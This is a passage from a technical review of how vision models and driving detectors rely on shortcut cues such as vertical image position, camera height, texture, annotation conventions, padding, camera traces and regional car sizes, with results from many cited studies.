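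*Why Far Looks Up* (2026) tested eleven vision-language models and found that misleading vertical position harmed performance more than misleading size in eight of them. It calls the confusion of "higher in the image" with "further away" vertical-distance entanglement. Position was also the more useful cue to learn. In the paper's pool of real photographs, the lower of two objects was closer in 76.3% of pairs with a clear difference in vertical position, while the larger was closer in 58.1% of pairs with a clear difference in size. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs via Depth Ordering* (2026) likewise reports that vision-language models order objects by depth more accurately when height in the image or relative size is available. None of these models is a vehicle detector, but the preference for vertical position clearly persists in models newer than the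 networks of 2019.

### A detector on a taller vehicle

For detectors, the most direct evidence comes from changing the camera's height. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied monocular 3D detectors. These use a single image to predict 3D boxes, each with a position in metres, a size and an orientation, so IoU compares volumes instead of areas. The team trained one such detector, GUP Net, on 25,000 images from the driving simulator CARLA, all taken from the height of a passenger car's camera. They tested it on another simulated town with the camera up to 0.70 m lower, as on a small delivery robot, or up to 0.76 m higher, as on a truck.

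| Average precision at IoU 0.7 (%) | 0.70 m lower | Training height | 0.76 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUP Net | 9.5 | 53.8 | 7.2 |
| GUP Net with ground-based depth only | 1.0 | 26.6 | 5.4 |
| CHARM3R (plain average of both depths) | 19.5 | 55.7 | 27.3 |
| Learned weighting of both depths | 8.3 | 56.5 | 9.5 |
| GUP Net trained at the height tested | 71.0 | 53.8 | 62.3 |

A detector trained at the new heights did better there than at car height (last row), so the loss did not occur because cars are harder to detect from those heights. Most of the loss came from wrong positions, and depth was the largest single source of error. Replacing only GUP Net's depth values with the true ones raised its AP from 9.5% to 34.8% at the lower height and from 7.2% to 39.0% at the higher one.

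GUP Net placed cars 0.63 m too near on average with the higher camera and 0.53 m too far with the lower one. These errors are close to the limit set by a 3D IoU threshold of 0.7, where an otherwise perfect box for a car 4 m long fails if it is shifted more than about 0.7 m along the car's length. At the looser threshold of 0.5, AP fell less steeply, from 76.5% to about 41% at both heights. The drop in the table is therefore largely due to less accurate placement of cars, and it does not mean that the detector failed to detect nine out of ten.

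The size of GUP Net's errors suggests that it used other information besides position, probably apparent size. If it had applied only the position formula with a fixed camera height of 1.65 m, raising the camera by 0.76 m would have made it place a car 20 m away at 13.7 m, an error of 6.3 m. Its average error was a tenth of that. The comparison is rough, because the average covers cars at many distances and errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but the difference is large enough to support this inference.

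### Why averaging two wrong distances helps

Kumar and colleagues explain the errors with two theorems. One concerns regressed depth, the distance a network predicts directly from the image. Suppose a network trained at a single camera height has learned that distance decreases linearly, by β metres for each pixel that the centre of a car is lower in the image. Raising the camera by ΔY moves a car at distance Z down by fΔY/Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. The network then predicts a distance that is too short by βfΔY/Z, and lowering the camera makes the prediction too long. The measured errors go in the same directions.

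The other theorem concerns ground-based depth, which the detector calculates from a predicted contact point using the position formula and the new camera height. According to the theorem, this distance is too long when the camera is higher and too short when it is lower. The measured errors also fit this pattern. For a detector that used only ground-based depth, they were +0.55 m with the higher camera and −0.80 m with the lower one.

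The proof does not explain those figures, though. With the new height, the formula gives

Z' = (Y + ΔY) / (Y/Z + ΔY/Z)

which is exactly Z, so on flat ground there should be no error at all. The proof drops ΔY/Z from the denominator because it is small, but keeps Y/Z, which is about equally small. The error it then derives, ZΔY/Y, comes to about 10 m for a car at 20 m and a camera raised from 1.5 m to 2.26 m, many times what the researchers measured. A more likely cause is that the network misplaces the contact point. It derives that point from the box using a correction learned at one camera height, and if the predicted point does not move down far enough when the camera rises, the distance comes out too long.

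Averaging works whatever the cause, because errors of −0.63 m and +0.55 m nearly cancel. CHARM3R averages the estimates inside the detector, and its average depth error stayed within 0.07 m at both extremes. Its AP at those extremes was two to four times that of plain GUP Net, but far below that of a detector trained at the right height. The errors do not fully cancel for distant cars, and both CHARM3R and plain GUP Net scored close to zero beyond 30 m.

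The learned weighting scored best at the training height but hardly better than plain GUP Net at other heights. While the camera stays at one height, regressed depth is more accurate than ground-based depth, so training would tend to give ground-based depth little weight. The plain average helps because training cannot adjust it. Adding a second camera height to the training data improved results at that height but not at the height still left out of training.

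These results come from a simulator with a flat road and an exactly known camera height. Kumar and colleagues also tried real images, training on nuScenes, filmed from a car at 1.51 m, and testing on CODa, filmed from a campus robot at 0.75 m. AP for cars at IoU 0.5 rose from 0.02% to 0.30%, against 28.56% for a detector trained on CODa. Both low scores are failures, and the datasets differ in much more than camera height, so this test is weak evidence on whether averaging would help on a real truck. The detectors are also older than the study. Besides GUP Net, it covers DEVIANT, from 2022, which lost about as much accuracy. Newer designs may respond differently.

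### Sound geometry or a shortcut?

Vertical position is a legitimate distance cue because it follows from camera geometry. Unlike apparent size, it lets a system estimate the distance to an object it has never seen before. It can still become a shortcut if a network is trained with one camera on mostly level roads. The network can then learn a direct rule from image row to distance that treats Y and y_h as constants, without losing accuracy on a test set from the same car. A detector may also learn to expect road users in a certain band of the image, but that affects whether it finds them rather than how it judges their distance.

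Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2024), in *GVDepth*, tested giving a depth network the camera's height, pitch and focal length explicitly. They trained on KITTI and measured the share of pixels whose estimated depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. A plain network reached 95.2% on KITTI, but only 11.0% on Waymo and 6.0% on Argoverse, two driving datasets filmed with other cameras. Another version predicted the image row at which each point, projected straight down, would meet the ground, then used the camera values to convert that row to a distance. It reached 78.6% on Waymo and 64.7% on Argoverse. A version based on object size reached 72.5% and 86.6%. So the position cue transfers fairly well when the system is given the camera's values, and most of the plain network's failure came from the camera constants it had learned in training.

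The values calibrated at the factory can change on the road. Braking tips the camera down and makes vehicles ahead seem further away, just when distance matters most. A heavy load in the boot tips it up and makes them seem nearer. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* cites earlier work that found errors above 10% even at moderate pitch angles, and corrects for pitch using lane markings or, where there are none, a network that predicts the horizon. *Predicting Road Surface Anomalies by Visual Tracking of a Preceding Vehicle* (2025) found that estimating pitch from the images over a speed bump worked better than using a smartphone's motion sensor, whose errors built up over time.

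Slopes are harder to correct for, because they cause errors even when the horizon is known exactly. If the road ahead climbs so that a car 50 m away stands half a metre above the plane under the camera, its contact point is only 1.15 m below the camera instead of 1.65 m, and the position formula gives a distance of 72 m. However, Koledić and colleagues found that on uneven ground the errors of their position-based network grew no faster than those of the size-based one. A trained network can apparently learn to compensate for some unevenness that the formula ignores.

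A new mounting height is easier to detect, because the two formulas must give the same distance. Setting them equal eliminates Z and gives the camera height, Y = H(y − y_h)/h. In the example, a car 1.5 m tall and 20 m away is 54 pixels high and touches the road 59.4 pixels below the horizon, which gives the correct camera height of 1.65 m. With the same camera on the truck, the contact point would be 86.8 pixels below the horizon, giving a height of 2.41 m. Mistaking a van for a car would distort one estimate, but an average over many vehicles on level road should reveal that the camera's height differs from the one the system assumes.

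## Do detectors recognise texture rather than shape?

Texture is part of the road user, unlike background and image position, but a detector that relies on it can still make mistakes. In *Trapped in texture bias?*, Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) give the example of a pedestrian in an unusually patterned dress, whom a model may miss even if it was trained on many images of pedestrians. A detector could also miss a bus covered in advertising, or any real vehicle if it was trained only on rendered ones.

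Most research on texture is about classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. Some is about segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, and only a little is about detectors. The results for classifiers still matter, because developers usually pretrain a detector's backbone as a classifier. But a detector also has to fit a box around the object, which may make it rely more on the outline.

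### Classifiers: a cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested classifiers on images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. They made these images with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the surface patterns of another. In one example, a cat repainted with elephant skin still looks like a cat to people, but ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, labelled it an Indian elephant.

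The researchers made 1,280 such images from 16 classes, including cars, trucks and bicycles. They then counted how often the answer matched the shape and how often it matched the texture:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

Ten people had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks. The score excludes answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture class, which were common for both people and networks.

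To test whether the texture bias came from the network's design or its training data, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet, the photo collection most used for pretraining, in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. Texture then no longer predicted the class. They checked this with a network that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five predictions included the right class for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photos but only 10.0% of the repainted ones. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, so they concluded that the texture bias came from the training data.

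### Classifiers: taking away one cue at a time

A model that recognises cars equally well by outline and by surface still has to give a single answer when the two conflict. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that this forced choice shows which cue is more salient rather than how much the model depends on it. They also object that style transfer repainted the background along with the object, which gave the texture class more of the picture, and that it carried over colour and fragments of shape. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

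Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of a single part. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly spares strong edges. They tested twenty people and a range of networks on 800 images.

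| Share of original accuracy kept (%) | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP ViT | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more performance from the 6-by-6 shuffle than from smoothing, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. A modern training recipe reduced that loss by about half without changing the architecture. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, came closest to people. MobileNetV3, a newer network than ResNet-50 and by far the smallest in the comparison, did worst of all. This could matter to a carmaker that wants a small network to save computing power.

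Some of the improvement may come from training on distortions similar to those in the tests. Burgert and colleagues point out that modern training recipes often include such distortions, for example blanking out a square of the image, which resembles shuffling patches.

### Where the two studies disagree

The two studies' findings overlap a good deal, although their titles contradict each other. Both found that a standard network depends on small local patterns more than people do, and that different training changes this. They differ partly over what to call those patterns. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region with the same statistics throughout, so a picture of many bottles side by side counts as a texture. They used pictures like this for man-made objects in particular. A "car texture" would contain pieces of wheels and windows, which Burgert and colleagues would call local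 shape.

The two studies also disagree about how well a standard network copes without surface detail. In the earlier study, networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, though Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such pictures look nothing like the photographs the networks were trained on. In the later study, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing, but the smoothing was mild. By the study's measurements, it left 52% of the texture in place, whereas the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. The network may have lost more accuracy from the shuffle simply because the shuffle removed more.

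Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, removed texture more thoroughly. Their method, edge-enhancing diffusion, lets colour spread freely along edges but less easily across them, especially where contrast is high. After thousands of small steps, a brick wall becomes a flat patch of colour with the same outline.

To remove shape, they scattered random points over the image and assigned every pixel to its nearest point, dividing the image into irregular pieces called Voronoi cells. They then filled each cell with a random piece of the same image.

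ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, kept 33% of its accuracy on the diffused images and 86% on the shuffled ones. This is the reverse of Burgert and colleagues' result for ResNet-50, although the cells were about as large as the squares in the 6-by-6 grid, roughly 40 pixels across. The two networks may have been trained differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the ranking of the two cues depends heavily on how experimenters remove them. The results for recent networks are more consistent. ConvNeXt, for instance, kept 84% of its accuracy on the diffused images and 97% on the shuffled ones, so it performed well when either cue was removed.

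### Segmentation: a shape score for street scenes

Heinert and colleagues also applied their method to segmentation networks for street scenes. They measured performance by mean IoU (mIoU), which compares predicted and labelled pixel regions instead of boxes and averages the result over the classes. If Q_S is a network's mIoU on diffused images and Q_T its mIoU on shuffled ones, its shape bias is

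S = (Q_S / s) / (Q_S / s + Q_T / t)

where s and t are the averages of Q_S and Q_T over a panel of networks. Dividing by these averages corrects for one kind of image being harder than the other.

*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness* (Hamscher, Heinert et al., 2025) uses s = 25.99 and t = 36.43 for Cityscapes. Its DeepLabV3+, an ordinary convolutional network, had an mIoU of 19.90 on diffused images and 29.83 on shuffled ones. Dividing these by s and t respectively gives 0.766 and 0.819, so the score is 0.766 / (0.766 + 0.819), or 0.48.

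A score of 0.5 means that a network has the same balance between the two cues as the panel average, not that it uses both equally. A different panel would give a different score. A network can also raise its score just by getting worse on shuffled images.

On Cityscapes, Heinert and colleagues report scores between 0.37 and 0.48 for convolutional networks and between 0.57 and 0.65 for transformers. The clearest comparison is Mask2Former, which scored 0.48 with a convolutional backbone and 0.57 with a transformer backbone. But every network they list lost roughly half or more of its mIoU on each kind of altered image, so all of them relied on both texture and shape.

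Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024), in *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, tested what a network can learn from each cue by training separate networks on versions of Cityscapes that contained only shape, only texture, or some combination of cues. Neither shape nor texture was clearly better, and networks with shape and colour but no texture did surprisingly well. Shape was more useful than texture for small objects and for pixels at object borders, which is plausible for a distant pedestrian, whose clothing may cover too few pixels to show any pattern.

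### Segmentation: training on painted streets

Hamscher and colleagues tried to increase shape bias by repainting the Cityscapes training images. They divided each image into Voronoi cells and gave every cell the style of a different painting, so a single car might have several unrelated textures. They also tried one painting for the whole image, repainting only some of the cells, and training on diffused images.

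| Training images for DeepLabV3+ | Shape bias | mIoU, diffused | mIoU, shuffled | mIoU, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.48 | 19.9 | 29.8 | 74.4 |
| One painting per image | 0.77 | 32.9 | 13.8 | 59.9 |
| 16 cells, all repainted | 0.79 | 41.4 | 15.9 | 63.4 |
| 16 cells, about half repainted | 0.66 | 28.5 | 20.8 | 71.1 |
| Diffused | 0.84 | 56.2 | 15.1 | 52.4 |

Repainting all 16 cells raised the shape bias from 0.48 to 0.79, partly because the network got worse on shuffled images. If it had improved on diffused images without getting worse on shuffled ones, its score would have been 0.66.

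The network's shape score improved, but its mIoU on ordinary images fell by 11 points. IoU fell only from 94.1 to 92.0 for cars, but from 81.7 to 73.2 for people, from 82.8 to 56.6 for buses and from 59.7 to 33.9 for motorcycles. The drop for people is a serious drawback in a driving system. Hamscher and colleagues suggest that the rarest classes got worse the most because the network had few examples to learn from, and that repainting makes motorcycles harder to tell from bicycles.

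However, the network was much more robust to noise, blur, low contrast and similar corruptions. On corrupted images it kept 54% of its ordinary mIoU, up from 27%. The doubling overstates the gain because the ordinary mIoU had fallen, but the average mIoU on corrupted images still rose from about 20 to about 34. Repainting half the cells looks like the better trade-off. It lowered mIoU on ordinary images by 3 points, and Hamscher and colleagues report that networks trained on partly repainted images were closer in robustness to those trained on fully repainted images than to the original network.

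### Detection: boxes in fog and snow

In their one test on detection, Geirhos and colleagues used their classifiers as backbones for Faster R-CNN and measured AP on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. A backbone trained on both ordinary and stylised images, then fine-tuned on ordinary ones, raised AP from 70.7% to 75.1%. They explained the gain by noting that bounding boxes follow an object's overall shape. However, the backbone trained only on stylised images had a shape bias of 81% but reached an AP of 70.6%, no better than the standard backbone. If shape bias explained the gain, this backbone should have improved AP too.

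A group that included some of the same researchers then stylised the detector's own training images. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) trained Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes in three ways. They tested it on clean images, on images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each, and on images with realistic synthetic fog.

| Training images for Faster R-CNN | AP, clean | AP, corrupted | AP, densest fog |
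|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.4 | 12.2 | 18.7 |
| Stylised only | 28.5 | 14.7 | 22.5 |
| Original and stylised | 36.3 | 17.2 | 26.2 |

Training on both original and stylised images barely reduced accuracy on clean images and gave the best results on corrupted ones. The gains were smaller in real driving footage. A detector trained on daytime images from BDD100k, a large driving dataset, had an AP of 21.5 at night, and adding stylised images raised this to 22.5. In snow, AP rose from 23.6 to 24.2. The gain in rain was similarly small, but many of the images labelled as rainy show little more than a wet road.

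Michaelis and colleagues measured robustness rather than shape bias. Fog and noise degrade the whole image, whereas the pedestrian in the patterned dress is clearly visible but has an unusual texture. A detector could get better at handling fog and noise without getting better at detecting that pedestrian.

In a study first presented in 2022, Theodoridis and colleagues tested 68 instance segmentation models, which detect objects and trace their outlines, on 61 versions of the COCO photographs. They restyled the whole image in some versions, and only the objects or only the background in others. Restyling only the objects preserves their outlines, so a person can easily spot them.

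Three designs (YOLACT++, SOTR and SOLOv2) were significantly more robust to unfamiliar textures than the rest, which included DETR and descendants of Faster R-CNN. This may be because all three build their masks without first cropping features from a candidate box, but they differ from the other models in other ways too. Deeper networks also improved robustness, while pretraining, data augmentation and longer training made little difference.

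This test is less informative about distant road users. The style-transfer software alters an image slightly even at zero strength, and this affects small objects most. A model may therefore miss a small restyled pedestrian because of the damaged outline rather than the new texture.

### Does shape bias cause robustness?

Stylised training increases both shape bias and robustness to corruption, and Geirhos and colleagues attributed the robustness to the shape bias. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* by increasing shape bias in another way. They trained classifiers on edge maps, which are line drawings made automatically from photographs, and then on a mixture of edge maps and the photographs.

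Mummadi and colleagues tested classifiers on 400 images whose shape and texture indicated different classes. A classifier trained only on photographs classified 63 of them by shape, compared with 144 after training with stylised images and 155 with edge maps. The classifiers trained on stylised images and on edge maps were equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but only stylised training considerably improved robustness. Repainting the edge maps in the styles of paintings gave the strongest shape bias of all. Blending the original photographs back into these pictures gave the best robustness but greatly reduced the shape bias. The researchers conclude that robustness comes from the variety of styles in training and that shape bias is a by-product.

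Those experiments covered only 20 classes and a small network, but Hamscher and colleagues found a similar pattern in street scenes. DeepLabV3+ trained with one painting per image had a shape bias of 0.77 and was about as robust to corruption as the ordinary network. With 16 repainted cells, its shape bias was only slightly higher, at 0.79, but its robustness doubled. Training on diffused images gave the highest shape bias but only a minor gain in robustness. SegFormer, the transformer they tested, did not follow this pattern. It was most robust with one or four paintings per image, which also gave it the highest shape bias of any repainting. Hamscher and colleagues, however, stress that shape bias and robustness rise together among the networks trained on repainted images.

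Heinert and colleagues compared a preference for shape with the ability to use either shape or texture alone as predictors of robustness to corruption in existing networks. Among 43 classifiers, shape bias from the cue-conflict test had a rank correlation of 0.79 with robustness. A simpler measure of the ability to use either cue, average accuracy on diffused and shuffled images relative to ordinary accuracy, had a correlation of 0.95. For segmentation of Cityscapes, shape bias was the better predictor. These correlations cannot establish cause, since the networks also differ in design, size and training data.

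Mummadi and colleagues took a classifier trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only the scaling and shifting values in its normalisation layers, which control how strongly each internal feature counts. Adjusting these values on stylised images was enough to raise shape bias considerably, and adjusting them on corrupted images improved robustness considerably. They infer that the network had already learned shape features and robust features from ordinary photographs but gave them little weight. If the same is true of detectors, a developer could change the balance between texture and shape in a detector already in use without retraining its whole backbone.

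## What do detectors pick up from the way a dataset was made?

Training teaches a detector to match boxes that annotators drew according to written rules. These rules differ between datasets, as do the cameras, cities and vehicles. A detector can learn these characteristics of a dataset along with what pedestrians and cars look like, and doing so raises its score on a test set made the same way.

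### Boxes drawn by rule

For *CityPersons* (2017), which added pedestrian boxes to the Cityscapes street scenes, annotators drew a line from the top of each person's head to the midpoint between the feet. The width of the box around that line is always 0.41 times its height. This fixed ratio keeps the box's proportions the same, even though a walking person's width changes with every stride. *WiderPerson* (2019) uses the same ratio for pedestrians and riders.

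If a dataset sets the width of every pedestrian box to 0.41 times its height, a pedestrian 100 pixels high gets a box 41 pixels wide. If that person is in mid-stride and 60 pixels wide, a detector that outlines the body exactly has an IoU of 41/60, or 0.68, with the annotated box. This counts as a match at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75, where a detector that ignores the legs and applies the ratio still matches. Training also favours the ratio, because it penalises any departure from the annotated box. Some detectors have a fixed ratio built in. *Mean Height Aided Post-Processing for Pedestrian Detection* (2024) describes one that predicts only a pedestrian's height and calculates the width from a constant ratio, so its boxes have the same shape for someone standing still and someone with outstretched arms.

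*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) specifies tight boxes instead of a fixed aspect ratio because pedestrians' proportions vary too much. *CrowdHuman* (2018) also allows boxes of any proportions.

Datasets also differ in how they label partly hidden people. Annotators of CityPersons and EuroCity Persons estimate where the hidden part of the body is, while those of *PanoPed* (2026) box only the visible part. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for tracking people in video, lets annotators base the estimate on expected size, shadows, reflections, and earlier and later frames. A detector that receives a single frame can't check the others, so it has to rely on typical proportions and on where people's feet usually are. This rule therefore encourages the use of context.

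Whether a detection counts can depend on whether boxes are drawn around the whole pedestrian or only the visible part. CityPersons measures visibility as the area of the visible box divided by the area of the full box. If the visible box lies inside the full one, this ratio is also their IoU. The benchmark requires an IoU of at least 0.5 with the full box, so a detector trained on visible parts could outline them perfectly and still be scored as missing every pedestrian who is less than 50% visible.

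Benchmarks also leave some people out of the score. The most common setting for CityPersons and Caltech, an older dataset filmed from a car in Los Angeles, counts only pedestrians at least 50 pixels high and 65% visible. With the 720-pixel focal length used in the distance examples, a person 1.7 m tall drops below 50 pixels beyond about 24 m (farther with a higher-resolution camera). A detector could miss everyone beyond that distance without lowering its score. CityPersons annotators also mark posters, statues and reflections of people as regions to ignore, where a detection usually counts as neither right nor wrong. If training skips these regions too, the detector isn't trained to distinguish pictures of people from real people, which may be one reason detectors report people on bus advertisements.

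### Position in the image

Padding lets convolutional layers use the fact that road users mostly appear in one band of the image, even though the layers apply the same filters everywhere. A 3-by-3 filter centred on a border pixel reaches one pixel beyond the image, and most networks fill the gap with zeros. The zeros cause an unusual response along the border, and each later layer can spread this response further inwards.

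*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) tested the effect of padding with a small network that had to predict image position. Without padding, the network could extract hardly any position information by itself. It did better with one ring of zeros around the image and better still with two. According to *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023), zero padding is known to reduce generalisation but remains popular because it gives better scores when training and test data come from the same source.

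In *Mind the Pad* (2020), zero padding gave a traffic-light detector blind spots, areas of the image where it missed lights. With mirror padding, which uses reflected border pixels instead of zeros, it detected lights placed there. After retraining, its average precision rose from 80.2% to 83.2% at the loosest overlap requirement and from 49.6% to 57.0% at the next loosest.

*Zone Evaluation* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how detection performance varies across the image. It divided COCO images into five nested zones, from an outer frame covering 36% of the area to a central rectangle covering 4%, and calculated AP separately for objects centred in each.

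| Detector | AP, whole image | AP, outer frame | AP, central rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 40.1 | 29.8 | 45.7 |
| GFocal | 40.1 | 31.1 | 43.8 |
| YOLOv5-m | 45.2 | 36.0 | 46.7 |
| Deformable DETR | 46.1 | 36.3 | 51.2 |

Every detector tested did worst in the outer frame of the image and best in the centre. GFocal's average precision (AP) ranged from 30.6 to 41.4 across five horizontal strips of the image, a division that suits driving better.

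A further test suggests that a learned preference for the centre does not explain this. Zheng and colleagues cut 14,976 objects out of Pascal VOC photographs, scaled them to one size and placed them in a 3-by-3 grid on black images. GFocal did no better in the middle cell than elsewhere. Objects from the centre of their original photograph were easier to detect, whichever cell they were in. Photographers aim at their subject, so objects near the edge probably differ in other ways, such as being out of focus or cut off by the frame.

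The result does not rule out position effects in driving detectors. Photographs in VOC and COCO show objects all over the image, so a detector trained on them has less to gain from position than one trained on footage from a fixed camera. The grid cells were also 200 pixels wide, whereas the blind spots affected small traffic lights. An easy way to check for position effects would be to run the grid test on a driving detector, with pedestrians 50 pixels high. Removing the padding cue is less attractive, because when Zheng and colleagues changed the padding in GFocal's final layers to a type that treats all positions alike, performance became more equal across zones, but AP fell in every zone.

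### Traces of the camera

Cameras and image software leave marks that people cannot see, such as traces of JPEG compression, sharpening and lens settings. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) investigates why vision encoders, which often serve as backbones, pick up these marks. A simple classifier using an encoder's features can predict how software processed an image, or what camera settings produced it, well above chance. Stojnić and colleagues suspected that this happens because such settings correlate with subject matter. For example, photographers use longer focal lengths for football than for plots of land.

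To test this, they recompressed the ImageNet training images. They randomly assigned each of the thousand classes one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings. Each image received its class's combination with probability *p*, and otherwise a random one. At *p* = 0 the compression was unrelated to the class, while at *p* = 1 knowing the settings narrowed the possible classes from a thousand to about 45.

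As the researchers strengthened the link between JPEG setting and class (*p*), a ResNet-50 became better at predicting the JPEG setting. It also became better at predicting the camera make and the amount of resizing, which they had not tied to the class. When the link was strong, the network's accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images recompressed in the same way as the training images. Anyone who had only the recompressed test images would have picked the network with the strongest shortcut as the best.

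Natural links are much weaker. The association between class and JPEG setting, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.047 in the standard ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. Encoders trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to these traces, though the two groups' training recipes also differed slightly. Another experiment used real camera settings and three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs with different strengths of association. The camera interfered most with matching images by content in the encoder trained on the set with the strongest association.

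These experiments tested encoders that represent a whole image, so applying their results to detectors is an inference. If one camera recorded the entire dataset, every image carries much the same traces, so a detector cannot use them to separate pedestrians from background. However, the detector also never trains on images from another lens or compression setting. If a developer merges a city dataset from one camera with a motorway dataset from another, the camera's trace predicts the number of pedestrians, and a detector could lower its confidence in pedestrians on any image from the motorway camera.

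### Pedestrian detectors on other datasets

Training on one dataset and testing on another exposes all these habits at once. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) tests eight detectors this way. It reports the miss rate, averaged over confidence thresholds that allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarms per image. In the table, the training set comes before the arrow and the test set after it.

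| Miss rate (%) | CityPersons → CityPersons | CityPersons → Caltech | Caltech → Caltech | Caltech → CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN adapted to pedestrians | 15.4 | 21.1 | 8.7 | 46.9 |
| Same detector without the adaptations | 24.1 | 17.6 | 12.2 | 52.4 |
| BGCNet (pedestrian detector) | 8.8 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 41.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN (general detector) | 11.2 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 36.5 |

The pedestrian detector BGCNet beat Cascade R-CNN, a general detector with the same backbone, whenever training and test images came from the same dataset, but lost whenever they came from different ones. Hasan and colleagues conclude that designers had tailored pedestrian detectors to the benchmarks through choices such as the sizes of the reference boxes. The two versions of Faster R-CNN support this in only one direction, since adapting the detector to pedestrians hurt when it was trained on CityPersons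 and tested on Caltech but helped when the datasets were swapped. *Pedestrian Detection* (2022) extended the comparison and again found that general detectors usually transfer better.

When a detector's design is tailored to one dataset, training it on new data may not remove the tailoring. CSP, another pedestrian detector, had a miss rate of 19.6% on EuroCity Persons after training on CityPersons, and 19.4% after training on EuroCity Persons itself. Switching the training data in the same way cut Cascade R-CNN's miss rate from 17.4% to 6.9%. Hasan and colleagues list CSP among the designs that constrain box proportions, which would suit EuroCity's tight boxes poorly. However, CSP fell furthest behind Cascade R-CNN on small pedestrians (a miss rate of 50.4% against 12.6%, both after training on EuroCity Persons), so box proportions probably do not fully explain the gap.

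Training on a different dataset can also work better than training on the benchmark's own data. Cascade R-CNN's miss rate on Caltech was 6.2% after training on Caltech, but 3.4% after training on CrowdHuman, whose images come from the web. CrowdHuman contains about 340,000 different people, compared with 1,273 in Caltech.

Newer detectors still perform worse on datasets they were not trained on. In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026), a YOLOv7 pedestrian detector trained only on KITTI reached an AP of 11.1% on BDD100k, 56.2 points below its in-domain result. The detector was trained without the usual pretraining, which probably made the drop larger. *Descriptor* (2026), which introduces a set of infrared and colour driving images, found that a person detector trained on LLVIP transferred poorly, although LLVIP is far larger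 than most of the driving datasets in the comparison.

### Car size learned in one country

The clearest case of a detector learning a local fact comes from lidar, a laser scanner that measures the positions of thousands of points around the vehicle. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained the lidar detector PointRCNN on each of five driving datasets and tested it on the others (*Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, 2020). On nearby, unobstructed cars in Waymo, which was recorded in the United States, the detector trained on Waymo had an AP of 85.3% at a 3D IoU of 0.7, while the one trained on KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe, had 11.9%.

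When Wang and colleagues tested lidar detectors trained on other datasets on KITTI, the detectors mostly found the cars but drew their boxes wrongly. With the required IoU relaxed to below 0.4, they did about as well as detectors trained on KITTI. The errors were largely in size. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup about 5 m long, and in Germany a hatchback about 4 m long. Lidar reaches only the near side of a car, so the detector has to estimate how far the rest extends, based on the cars in its training data. A box 20% too short still has an IoU of 0.8 if it is otherwise correct. If it is also 10% too narrow and 10% too low, the IoU is 0.65 and the car counts as missed.

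Giving each detected car its true size, without changing the box's position or direction, raised the AP from 11.9% to 77.1%. This overstates the role of size, because no working detector receives true sizes. On Argoverse, another American dataset, the same correction raised the KITTI detector's AP to 65.7%, higher than the 57.8% achieved by a detector trained on Argoverse itself. For a fairer estimate, the researchers resized the cars in the KITTI training data, both boxes and laser points, by the average size difference between KITTI and Waymo, then trained the detector further. Its AP on Waymo rose to 53.3%, closing a little over half of the gap. Further training on ten labelled Waymo scenes gave 70.9%.

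The average car size a detector learns in one country is good evidence there, just as pavement is good evidence of pedestrians in a city. Newer work still treats reliance on car size as a problem. *CornerPoint3D* (2025) proposes predicting a car's nearest corner instead of its centre, since the laser reaches that corner but not the centre.

### What a drop does not prove

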